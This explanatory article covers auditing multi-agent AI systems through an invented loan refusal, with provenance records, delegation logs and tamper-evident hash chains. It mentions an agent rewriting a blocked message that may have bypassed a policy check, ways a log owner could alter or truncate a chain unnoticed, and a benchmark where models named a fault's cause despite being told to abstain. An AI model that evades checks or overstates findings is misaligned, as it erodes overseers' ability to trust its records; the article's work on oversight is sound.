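# Auditability and explainability of high-risk AI systems: what judges, engineers and compliance teams can learn from the record

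## How a multi-agent analysis system reaches a decision, and who has to understand it

An AI system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish what it did in a particular case, whether the rules allowed it and who was responsible. It is explainable if people can find out which factors produced its conclusion. Both properties matter most in high-risk systems, which are used where errors can cause serious harm, for example in lending, hiring or medicine. Both are harder to achieve when several AI models divide the analysis behind a decision.

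### Language models, agents and orchestrators

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A model only produces text on its own, so it needs a tool to look up a credit file. In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, naming the tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software then carries out the request and adds the result to the text from which the model continues.

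An agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and tools and acts in steps. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In a multi-agent analysis system, several agents divide up an analysis, pass results to each other and produce one conclusion. An orchestrator assigns the work and decides which agent acts next. It can be an agent itself or ordinary code that follows a fixed order.

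In Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator is a lead agent that analyses the question, saves a plan and creates subagents. It gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and limits on its task. The subagents search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether more research is needed, and a separate agent then matches the claims to their sources. In an internal test using models that Anthropic has since replaced, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent. Multi-agent systems also used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the engineers attributed most of the gain to this extra reading and writing.

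The result concerns broad searches, where subagents can work independently. At the time, the engineers considered multi-agent systems a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents. Credit analysis has such dependencies, because nobody can judge whether a borrower can afford a loan until somebody has established the borrower's income.

### An invented loan case

The following case and its figures are invented. A lender uses a software firm's system to analyse consumer loan applications. An applicant asks for a loan with repayments of 700 euros a month and uploads a payslip showing a monthly income of 4,200 euros and a job start date eight months ago.

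The orchestrator passes the payslip to the document reader, an agent that turns documents into data fields. The reader wrongly records the income as 2,400 euros. The income analyst receives that figure without the payslip and rates the income as steady but modest. The risk analyst uses the same figure to calculate that the repayment would take 29 per cent of monthly income. With the correct income, the result would have been 17 per cent. The system applies no fixed limit to this percentage, and the risk analyst weighs the file as a whole. It writes a short memo that recommends refusal, citing the low income and the eight months in the job. The reviewer, an agent that checks each file before a person sees it, passes this one. A human loan officer signs, and the lender refuses the applicant.

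Both analysts calculated correctly, but from a wrong number. The refusal doesn't show whether the reviewer opened the payslip or only checked that the other agents' reports agreed with one another.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, classes a system as high-risk if it falls into certain categories, including the uses listed in the Act's *Annex III*. According to the law firm William Fry's summary, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. Under the draft, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is a high-risk use. On that reading, the lender could hardly treat the document reader as a text-recognition step outside the rules. In the Act's terms, the software firm is the provider because it develops the system, and the lender is the deployer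 because it uses the system. Their duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

### Why the result is hard to trace

In the loan case, the risk analyst's input is another agent's output, which already contains the error. If a single model had read the payslip and recommended refusal, an investigator could compare the payslip with the recommendation and look for the mistake, though the model's reasons might still be obscure.

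Agents are designed to pass on less than they read. Anthropic's subagents filter what they find so that the lead agent does not have to process all of it. However, a condensed result looks the same whether or not the agent read its source correctly. The risk analyst receives the figure of 2,400 euros with no sign that it is a misreading.

Running the case again may not reproduce the error. Anthropic's engineers found that agents took different paths between runs, even with identical prompts. If an engineer feeds in the same payslip tomorrow, the reader may well record 4,200 euros, leaving no error to examine. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust and security in multi-agent systems, lists this randomness among the obstacles to tracing, verification and compliance auditing.

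Some failures also arise from the interaction between agents rather than from any single agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes failures caused by poor coordination, feedback loops or errors that spread from one agent to the next. Safeguards for individual agents do not fully capture these failures. Anthropic's early system produced a mild example. The lead agent gave its subagents an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one of them explored the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Each search may have been competent, but the lead agent had divided the task badly. In the loan case, the reader made the error, but the application was refused only because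 the reviewer then let the error through, perhaps because an instruction had pointed it at the wrong check.

A log can record every action in a chain of delegation without showing who delegated the task. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows one agent calling an outside service and receiving sensitive data, but omits that another agent had delegated the task. Anyone who relies on that log will identify the agent that made the call but miss the one that delegated it.

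When users complained that Anthropic's agents were "not finding obvious information", the company's engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools until they recorded full traces of the system in use. They give no figures for how often tracing found the cause, so this is one company's experience rather than a measurement. But the engineers needed the traces even though they had built the system and had full access to it, which a judge or an applicant will not have.

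### Records, monitoring and accountability

A trace records the steps of one run in order, with each step's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and the agent that acted. In the loan case, it would start with the orchestrator handing over the payslip and end with the officer's signature. The order alone does not show which steps depended on others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, therefore does not treat two steps as linked just because one followed the other. For example, the risk analyst ran just after the income analyst but may not have used its report.

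A provenance record adds links to a trace, showing which data, versions, agents and people each result came from. With those links, an investigator can follow the 29 per cent in the risk memo back to the figure of 2,400 euros, then to the document reader and the version of the model behind it, and finally to the payslip, where the figure is 4,200 euros.

Auditability depends on such records. Casper and Mindermann define it as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. They make the orchestrator's operator responsible for keeping the records coherent across all the agents in a multi-agent system.

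Monitoring, by contrast, means watching a system while it runs so that someone can step in when something looks abnormal. In the loan case, nothing did. Every agent finished, no tool failed, the reviewer passed the file, and lenders routinely refuse loans. Anthropic monitors its agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions without reading individual conversations, to protect users' privacy. This suits spotting widespread faults, but it would miss a wrong digit in one applicant's file, because the error is in the content. Observability dashboards, which show operators a system's internal events, can have a similar gap. Nian and colleagues point out that a dashboard can record every prompt and the name of every tool while omitting who approved an action, what category of data it touched, or whether anyone has altered the record since.

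Auditability serves accountability, which Nian and colleagues define as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. Auditing is the process of making those judgments from the evidence, which has to meet five conditions. They hold that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable, but an auditable system is not necessarily accountable. If the lender keeps a flawless record and nobody examines it, the mistaken refusal stands and nobody is held responsible.

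### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of the factors that produced a conclusion, where changing those factors would have changed the conclusion. A justification consists of reasons that would support the conclusion, whether or not they produced it. In the loan case, the figure of 2,400 euros may well have produced the refusal, but it cannot justify it because the figure is false. Eight months in a job might justify some caution, but may have had no effect on the recommendation. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that merely influence it, and observe that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action "while supporting nothing".

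*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms more loosely. It defines explainability as the capacity to provide rationales or justifications after the fact, in terms that make sense to users, and reserves interpretability for insight into a model's internal workings. By that definition, the risk memo already explains the refusal. The paper lists faithfulness, which is how closely a stated explanation matches what actually drove the output, as a separate objective. The applicant needs an explanation in the stricter sense, which requires faithfulness, because the practical question is whether a corrected income would change the answer.

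### Who has to decide what

The refusal gives different people different things to decide, and a document that serves one of them may be useless to another.

| Reader | What the reader must decide | In the loan case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | Which component failed, and how to repair it | Whether to change the document reader, the reviewer or the hand-over between agents |
| Compliance team | Whether the lender followed the rules, and whether it can prove that | Whether the reviewer and the officer made the checks that the lender's procedure requires, and what evidence shows it |
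| Judge | Whether the system's output is reliable, or whether the decision about this person was lawful | Whether the risk memo can serve as evidence, or whether the lender could lawfully refuse on a wrong income |
| Applicant | What to contest | The recorded income, the weight of eight months in the job, or both |

Raza and colleagues propose that a single trace could give each audience a separate view. Developers would get full execution traces, auditors signed records that they can replay, regulators compliance reports and incident logs, and end users plain-language summaries with a way to appeal. The scheme fits a loan imperfectly, because the end user of the lender's system is the loan officer. The applicant is one of the "affected third parties", for whom the proposal mainly offers population-level reports, fairness dashboards and appeal portals. The applicant could not learn from a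 dashboard of refusal rates that the system had misread a payslip. Judges are not among the audiences, although a court may have to rule on the same trace without an engineer's knowledge of the system.

### What happened, whether it was allowed, and why

The trace records what happened. If it is complete and nobody has tampered with it, the engineer can find the step where 4,200 became 2,400, and the applicant can point to that step.

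Judging whether an agent's action was allowed requires a rule as well as a record. Suppose the lender's procedure requires the reviewer agent to compare each extracted figure with the source document. The record of its tool calls shows whether it opened the payslip, which it had to do to check the figures taken from it. Without that rule, the same record shows only what the reviewer did.

It is harder to establish why the risk analyst recommended refusal, because the trace does not contain the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can show that an agent produced a message, but not whether the outcome would have differed without it. Finding that out takes an experiment, such as rerunning the case with a different income. The memo does not settle the question either. It is written reasoning, which is text that a model produces before or with its answer, and so it is another output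 of the model, not a record of the computation behind the recommendation. It may cite a passage the model did not use, or omit something that affected the recommendation.

The audit that Nian and colleagues describe covers what happened, whether the system complied and who was responsible. They considered interpretability as a further requirement and concluded that it depends largely on how fully the record preserves each action. That is reasonable for understanding what a system did. But while a complete record would prove that the risk analyst worked from an income of 2,400 euros, it would not show the applicant whether the same agent would have recommended the loan at 4,200 euros or refused it anyway because of the eight months.

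## What a record must contain for an audit to reach a verdict

Nian and colleagues base their account of auditability on a five-part verdict, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), which covers the action, its context, the finding on compliance, the person or component responsible, and the guarantee that protects the record. An auditor who examined the loan refusal might report that the system sent a refusal, that a loan officer had signed it beforehand, that this satisfied the lender's approval rule, that the officer was responsible, and that nobody had altered the log since. Each part requires its own condition, and a system can meet four of the conditions and still fail the fifth.

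### The five conditions

| Part of the verdict | Condition | Main measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Action recoverability: the record shows what the system did | Share of relevant actions recorded, and share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
| Context | Lifecycle coverage: the record shows the phases of the run, including retries and approvals | Share of phases that the record shows |
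| Compliance | Policy checkability: the record contains what the rules need | Share of rules that the record can decide |
| Responsibility | Responsibility attribution: the record links each action to whoever set it in motion | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility |
| Trustworthiness | Evidence integrity: nobody can change the record unnoticed | A four-level scale, from no protection to digitally signed entries |

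Action recoverability needs two measures, one of how many actions a log records and one of how much detail it keeps about each. A log can record every action and still be useless if, for example, it shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result.

A record needs context because the same action can follow from very different histories. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent bypassed the check.

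They also propose measures of how well an audit works, such as the delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it. These measures do not affect whether a run counts as auditable, so a run can be auditable even if that delay is long.

### The measures on a ten-step run

The loan run might have ten steps, counting a final one for sending the refusal letter. Suppose four fields are enough to reconstruct any step: who acted, the input, the output and the time.

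| Step | Relevant action? | Fields in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Orchestrator hands the payslip to the document reader | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| 2. Document reader extracts the income with a tool | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| 3. Orchestrator passes the income to the income analyst | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| 4. Income analyst writes its rating | No | Not counted |
| 5. Orchestrator passes the income to the risk analyst | Yes | 2 of 4 |
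| 6. Risk analyst calculates the 29 per cent with a tool | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| 7. Risk analyst writes its memo | No | Not counted |
| 8. Reviewer checks and passes the file | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| 9. Loan officer signs | Yes | No entry |
| 10. Software sends the refusal | Yes | 4 of 4 |

The lender counts tool calls, hand-overs, approvals and outgoing messages as relevant actions, but not the two steps where an agent only writes text. The log contains seven of the eight relevant actions, or 87.5 per cent, because the officer signs in a separate case-management system. For those seven actions, the log holds 21 of the 28 fields it should, or 75 per cent. The run has five phases (reading, analysis, review, approval and dispatch), and the log covers four of them, or 80 per cent.

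These look like respectable figures for a log. But the missing step is the approval, and the lender has a rule about approvals.

### A rule that the log cannot decide

The rule requires human approval before a refusal goes out. To check compliance, an auditor must know that a refusal went out, whether a person approved it, and which came first. The lender's log has no approval field. The officer did sign, so the lender complied, but the log would be identical if the officer had not signed. The correct finding is therefore "undecidable from this record", rather than "complied" or "violated".

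Nian and colleagues state the general proposition that a rule is undecidable if some field it needs is missing from the entries for every step that could help to decide it. This follows because a decision requires every needed field to appear somewhere in those entries. The proposition holds however many entries there are, so the lender could log every token that its agents produce and still be unable to show that anyone approved the refusal.

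The authors concede that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule. In practice, a compliance team can compare its rules with the log's list of fields before the system processes any applications, and find out which rules it will never be able to check.

A field is necessary only if no verdict is possible without it in the case at hand, so the necessary fields can be fewer than those the rule mentions. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) addresses this problem for American health-privacy law. One of its sample rules allows a hospital to send out a patient's data if the patient has consented, or if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment. When the log shows consent, the rule is satisfied even if the log contains nothing about the recipient.

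In their method, each elementary statement is true, false or unknown according to the log. An algorithm evaluates as much of the rule as it can and returns the rest to be checked against later records. New records can make an unknown statement true or false, but they never change a settled one. A rule that is undecidable from one log can therefore become decidable when records are added. The case-management system holds the officer's signature, so the auditor can decide the approval rule by joining that record to the agents' log. If no system had stored the signature, further analysis of the log could not recover it.

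An approval without a time would not be enough either, because the rule requires prior approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on an exercise that replayed existing agent logs through software that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the software could do little more than flag risky types of action. With logs like these, it could have marked every one of the lender's refusals as requiring approval, but could not have shown which refusals had it.

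Guidance on logging can leave the same gap. Casper and Mindermann advise developers to capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. Their list does not name approvals, so a developer who followed it fully could still produce the lender's log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a scheme that records approvals and waivers as separate events, with their reasons and scope. In one example, a bank has to establish who approved the version of a mortgage assistant that misadvised a customer. The scheme follows a model from training to deployment, so it would show who approved a new version of the lender's document reader. The lender's log also needs an entry of the same kind for the approval of each individual refusal.

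*Operational Identity* (2026) defines an audit with three possible outcomes, pass, fail and indeterminate, and gives an indeterminate result the same standing as no examination. Otherwise a system that nobody can examine could be mistaken for one that conforms. If a lender's log of a thousand refusals lacked the information needed to decide whether any of them broke a rule, a compliance report that found "no violations" in it would be true but worthless as evidence that the lender complied.

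Automated auditors can name a cause even when the record cannot identify one. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) includes pairs of failed runs in which the fault began at different steps but the visible records were identical, so no method could tell them apart. The models were told to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. On the fuller of these ambiguous records, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5 per cent of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. A stricter prompt, which asked the models to eliminate rival explanations first, reduced Claude Opus 5's rate to zero but did not change the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. The runs were synthetic, so the percentages may not carry over to a working system. A lender that uses a language model to audit its logs should still test it on records that cannot support an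 answer.

### Before, during and after a run

An auditor cannot learn everything at a single stage. Nian and colleagues group the available methods by what each can observe and what it can still change: checks before deployment, controls during a run and reconstruction afterwards.

Before deployment, an engineer can read the lender's code and notice that the function that sends refusals does not require an approval. The lender can then fix the fault before it affects anyone. But the code cannot show what happened to a particular applicant, and an approval step in the code may fail or go unused.

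During a run, software can hold back the letter until the officer approves it, and log the approval at that moment. The run is the only time when anyone can both stop an action and create first-hand evidence of it. However, the software can record only what happens inside the system, and it tends to be more reliable at recording which component acted than at recording the chain of delegation behind the action.

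An investigator working afterwards knows how the case ended and can combine records from several organisations, which is how they would find the signature in the case-management system. They can sometimes infer missing details from the records that survive, but they cannot restore a field that left no trace.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the framework, tested auditing methods at all three points. Before a run, the methods had to identify tools that an agent had but did not need, across 1,187 configurations. A rule-based scanner scored 0.654 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, while flagging every tool scored 0.601. During runs of a benchmark in which agents use tools to serve users, no method reached the authors' bar of 0.70 for predicting failure, where 0.5 is chance. The authors stress that such scores alone cannot show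 whether the record contained too little information or the method was too weak. The scores do suggest that a lender should not expect an early check to replace a good record.

### What a scan of six projects can show

Nian and colleagues used a scan of six prominent open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, to find out how ready public agent software is for auditing. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanner, which reads code and configuration files without running them. It looks for weaknesses such as exposed passwords, excessive permissions and tools that pass unchecked input to dangerous operations. The scan produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them (44 per cent) as critical. About 64 per cent of all findings concerned tools that accept unvalidated input from the model.

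The authors treat the scan as indirect evidence about auditability. The findings do not include a count of missing log entries, but the authors reason that a system must be secure before it can be audited. If agents do not authenticate themselves to one another, for example, nobody can reliably tell from a log which of them gave an instruction. The authors argue that systems that fail at basic security are unlikely to meet the more demanding requirements of an audit.

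That is plausible, but the connection is looser than the paper suggests, since a tool can accept dangerous input and still log every call in full, or be secure and log nothing. The total of 617 findings is also hard to interpret. On its own test set, the scanner found 40 of 42 known weaknesses with six false alarms, which is good. But when a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because they reflected permissions that the designers had intended. The paper gives severity and confidence ratings for the 617 findings, but no comparable sorting. The scan is a reason to look at these projects' logs, which somebody still has to do.

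### Two proposed summary documents

Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure about a whole system that an auditor can read before turning to the raw log. It covers six points: which actions the system records, which phases it covers, which rules software can check, how far back it traces responsibility, what protects the record, and what happens if logs are missing. They fill in a sample card for a tool that intercepts agents' actions, and note on it that the tool does not cover chains of delegation.

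Raza and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which accompanies a single decision. It contains a summary of the plan with the alternatives the agent rejected, references to the evidence, the tool calls with their results and errors, any guardrails or group disparities that the decision triggered, signatures with timestamps, and an estimate of the resources used. Before releasing the decision, software checks that the signatures are present, the packet matches the trace, the steps agree sufficiently with the plan, and the disparity between groups is below a limit. If a check fails, the software flags the decision, notifies a person and rolls the action back.

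The two documents would have helped the lender at different times. Before the purchase, a candidly written card would have let the compliance team see that the log recorded no approvals, but only if someone noticed that they were missing from the list of recorded actions. The packet would have added to the applicant's file a compact record of how the income figure passed from agent to agent.

However, the packet's release checks could have let the refusal through. They compare the packet with the trace, which contains the wrong income, and do not require a comparison with the payslip. The disparity check is also hard to apply to a single loan, because a difference between groups normally shows only across many decisions, and the proposal does not explain where the figure for one decision should come from. The list of contents does not include a human approval either. The sample packet has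 an "operator" signature, but the operator may have certified the packet without agreeing with the refusal.

Little evidence supports either document yet. Raza and colleagues present a survey and leave tests on deployed systems and with users to future work. The sample card describes a tool from the same research group as the card.

### Where the framework stops

The framework formally defines a run as auditable if its measures reach certain thresholds. Nian and colleagues leave these thresholds to whoever deploys the system and offer no method for setting them. Some freedom is sensible, since a film recommendation does not need as full a record as a loan refusal. But the deployer is often the party under audit, and it also decides which actions count as relevant. If the lender had counted the two writing steps as relevant and the log had omitted them, the share of relevant actions recorded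 would have fallen from 87.5 to 70 per cent.

An average can also hide a missing verdict on an important rule. Suppose the lender has twenty rules and can decide all of them except the one on approval. With 95 per cent of the rules decidable, the run would pass a 90 per cent threshold for auditability, although nobody can establish whether a human approved the refusal. The paper's stricter definition of accountability requires a verdict on every relevant rule. A lender would do better to name the rules that must always be decidable than to rely on a percentage.

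The measures are also difficult to take. The figure of 87.5 per cent depends on knowing from a source outside the log that the officer signed, because an auditor who has only the log cannot count the actions it left out. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for phases, where a gap may mean either that a phase did not happen or that nobody recorded it. Wang and colleagues class trace completeness as a proposed measure that still has no agreed definition. For now, such figures suit test runs, where the tester knows every step in advance. Nobody has yet carried out the whole procedure. The authors tested separate parts of it with their own tools but have not produced a full verdict on a deployed system.

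The framework's largest restriction is that it covers only rules that software can check from recorded fields, such as whether an approval came before a refusal. A study by Garg and colleagues gives some idea of how much this leaves out. Of the 84 clauses of the American health-privacy rule that govern the transmission of data, they estimated that software could settle every condition in only 17, and at least 80 per cent of the conditions in another 24. The remaining conditions depended on matters such as what a hospital believed or whether a reply was feasible, which their method leaves to a person.

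Lending rules also mix requirements that a log entry can verify with requirements that the same entry can't. A log with an approval field and a timestamp could prove that the officer signed before the letter went out. But if the rule required the officer to give the application proper consideration, the entry would show only when the officer signed.

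## How a provenance record is built, linked and protected

An investigator cannot recover data that nobody recorded, so the lender has to design its provenance record before the first application arrives. It must decide what the software records at each step, how the entries link to one another, and who can change them afterwards.

### Capturing a step

When the document reader takes the income from the payslip, a full entry for that step might contain the following. The version numbers are invented, like the rest of the case.

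| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Time | Start and end of the step |
| Acting agent | Document reader, version 3.2 |
| Model | The model that the software requested, and the exact version that answered |
| Prompt | Version 14 of the reader's instructions, with the full text |
| Settings | Those that control the randomness of the output |
| Input | The payslip and the orchestrator's request |
| Tool call | Text extraction, with the file and page number as arguments |
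| Tool result | The full text that the tool returned |
| Output | Monthly income: 2,400 euros |
| Parent step | The orchestrator's hand-over |

A provenance record needs separate fields for the tool's result and the agent's output because an error could arise in either. For example, a page might list 4,200 euros while the agent reports 2,400. If the tool returned 4,200, the model miscopied the figure. If the tool returned 2,400, it misread the page and the model copied its result correctly. These faults need different repairs, and an engineer could not tell them apart from the output alone.

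Ojewale and colleagues list what the bank in their mortgage example would need, including the model version in use, the prompt templates, the generation settings and any emergency fixes. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, deployment logs and email threads. If each entry includes its own version numbers, nobody has to work out months later which instructions the reader had on the day of the refusal.

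The provider and the lender also need common names for these fields to link their records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets formats for recording what software does, publishes such names for agents. It records each operation as a span, which has a start, an end and a pointer to the larger operation that contains it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model requested, the model that responded, the randomness settings and the number of tokens.

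Recording the full instructions, inputs and outputs is optional, however, and the conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data. A lender that kept the defaults would know that the document reader ran, which model it ran on and how many tokens it used, but would have no record of the 2,400 euros. The fields for calling an agent also lack a separate version number for the prompt, so the lender would have to add one.

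The conventions are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.41 added a span for a whole workflow and separated calls to remote agents from calls within one process. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they were still marked "Development" there and had no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026). A lender that adopts the conventions should record with each trace which version it used, because a query written for today's field names may miss records made under later ones.

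Spans nest, so the trace of the loan run looks like an outline:

- Loan application
  - Document reader
    - Tool call: extract the text of the payslip
    - Model call: record the income
  - Income analyst
    - Model call: write the rating
  - Risk analyst
    - Tool call: calculate the repayment as a share of income
    - Model call: write the memo
  - Reviewer
    - Model call: check and pass the file
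  - Loan officer: approve the refusal
  - Mail software: send the letter

The outline places the text extraction inside the document reader's turn. But it lists the document reader and the risk analyst side by side and doesn't show that a figure passed from one to the other.

### From an outline to a graph

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a general model for such links, the PROV data model. Wang and colleagues still draw on that version in their 2026 survey. PROV has three kinds of element: entities, such as documents and data; activities, which use and produce entities; and agents, which can be any responsible person, organisation or program.

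In the loan case, the text extraction is an activity that used the payslip and generated the income record. The document reader was responsible for the extraction and acted on behalf of the orchestrator. A second activity, the risk calculation, used the income record and generated the figure of 29 per cent. The lender can follow these links back through the graph from the 29 per cent to the payslip. Once it knows that version 3.2 of the reader misread one payslip, it can also follow the graph forward to every other application that version handled. The reviewer would have seen from the graph that the income analyst and the risk analyst took their figure from the same record, so the agreement between their reports did not confirm the income.

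Links through a tool call are easy to record because the call has explicit arguments and results, but links through a model call are harder. If the risk analyst's input contains five documents, software can record that all five went in, but not which of them affected the memo.

### Linking a claim to its source document

The risk memo lists the applicant's income as 2,400 euros. To link that claim to its source, the software has to store an identifier for the payslip, the page, and the place on the page where the figure appears. The loan officer can then open the payslip at that spot.

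Wang and colleagues distinguish two links that are easy to confuse in such a reference. A derivation link records where the content of a claim came from, and a support link records that the source backs the claim. The figure in the memo derives from the payslip, through the document reader, but the payslip contradicts it. Wang and colleagues call a claim with a derivation link but no support an attributable hallucination. On the officer's screen it might appear as "Income: 2,400 euros (payslip, page 1)", which looks better sourced than a figure with no reference.

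Their remedy is a third label, the candidate link, for cases where content may have flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has recorded whether the source supports or invalidates it. The lender could store every new reference as a candidate and upgrade it only after a check. The check would have to use the image of the payslip, because a comparison with the extracted text would repeat any error the text-extraction tool had made.

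A figure is easy to check against its source, since a person can compare two numbers in seconds. The income analyst's phrase "steady but modest" is harder to check, because it rests on a judgement about several payments and someone has to decide what would count as support for it. It also matters whether a model or logging software made the link. A reference that the risk analyst wrote into its own memo is itself model output, whereas software that logs a file as it passes between agents creates its link independently of what the model writes. No benchmark in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from source to final claim, so a supplier who advertises complete source links has no common test to cite.

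### Recording who delegated what

The graph also has to show on whose authority each agent acted. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four types of record for this.

| Record | What it captures | In the loan case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | Instructions, answers, approvals and refusals | The loan officer approves the refusal |
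| Action | An action, at the point where it takes effect | The mail software accepts the letter |
| Delegation | A grant of authority, with its scope and limits | The orchestrator lets the document reader open this applicant's payslip for 30 minutes |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | After the officer's approval, the system may send the letter |

Every record includes a time, an identifier for the whole run and a pointer to the event that led to it. An action record also names the agent that acted, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acted, and the chain of delegation between them. For the text extraction, that chain would run from the lender to the orchestrator to the document reader. Agents may add names to the chain but may not remove or reorder earlier ones. With these fields, a log could no longer omit the agent that delegated a task.

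The lender would gain most from approval records, which its existing log lacks. Under the proposal, the officer's approval would produce an interaction record, and the resulting change in authority would produce another record with its own timestamp. An auditor could then check that the approval came before the letter.

Under the proposal, a service that receives a request records it as it arrived, and a store separate from the agent keeps the records, so the audit does not rely on agents to describe their own actions. If the orchestrator reported sending one letter and the mail software had logged two, the auditor would see the discrepancy.

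Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the roles collude. The second condition is plausible for a lender, because the same company may run the agents, the case-management system and the mail software. No collusion between organisations would then be necessary.

The document is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and has no official standing yet. It was revised in September 2026 and expires in March 2027 unless it is revised again. Its field names are placeholders. On 6 July 2026 the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). A lender can copy the draft's structure now but can't claim to follow a standard.

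### A hash chain with three entries

Links between entries are of little use if someone can change the entries without being detected. The usual defence starts with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a small change to the text gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under the functions in current use.

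A hash chain ties each entry to the one before it:

h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i-1))

H is the hash function, and the first entry uses an agreed starting value, h_0. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system in which H is SHA-256, a widely used standard. The system writes each entry in a fixed format before hashing it, because otherwise two copies with the same content but different spacing would have different hashes.

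Suppose the lender's log has three entries, and someone later changes the income in the second from 2,400 to 4,200 euros to hide the misreading. An auditor recomputes the chain from the start. The hashes here are invented and cut to four characters.

| Entry | Stored hash | Hash after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Orchestrator hands over the payslip | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Document reader records the income | a94f | e2d8 |
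| 3. Risk analyst calculates 29 per cent | 3b60 | 51c7 |

The first entry still matches its recorded hash. The second no longer does because its text has changed, and the third also fails, although nobody changed it, because its hash depends on the hash of the second.

The editor could replace a94f with e2d8 so that the second entry passes, but the third would still fail. If the editor also replaced 3b60 with 51c7, the whole chain would verify with the altered income in it. Anyone who can write to the whole log can do this, because the function is public and needs no secret, and a computer can rerun it quickly even over a long log. The chain alone therefore catches careless or partial edits, but it does not stop its owner from rebuilding it.

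Deleting the newest entries takes even less effort, because the remaining entries are intact. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a test of such a log. The check caught altered entries and forged signatures at the affected entry, but missed entries deleted from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should have been.

### Signatures and an outside witness

A digital signature adds the missing secret, a private key. The signer uses this key to compute a signature from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who gets into the log without the private key can no longer rebuild the chain, because the new entries would need new signatures.

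If the owner of the log also holds the key, it can alter records and re-sign them whenever it likes. Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of their integrity scale because outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system. But an applicant in a dispute with a lender that holds the key would still have to trust the lender not to have changed the records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a separate draft format for agent logs, requires the chain but makes signatures optional, so a log could follow the format and have no protection against its owner and little against an intruder.

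One solution is to give the key to an independent recording service. Another is to send the latest hash to an outside witness at regular intervals. If the witness had received 3b60 on the day of the refusal, it could tell that the lender had rebuilt the chain, because the rebuilt chain ends in 51c7. The witness could also detect a deletion, because 3b60 would no longer appear in the shortened log.

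In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, the witness is a transparency log, an append-only register that issues a receipt for each record and shows every reader the same history. The lender can register a hash without disclosing the applicant's data, but the registration still reveals that something happened at that time. Where one register might be compromised, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend using several and checking that their contents match.

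*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) rates the cost per event of other witnesses as negligible for a signed digest, low for a transparency log or a timestamping authority, and medium for a blockchain. A lender probably does not need a blockchain if its auditor could hold the hashes.

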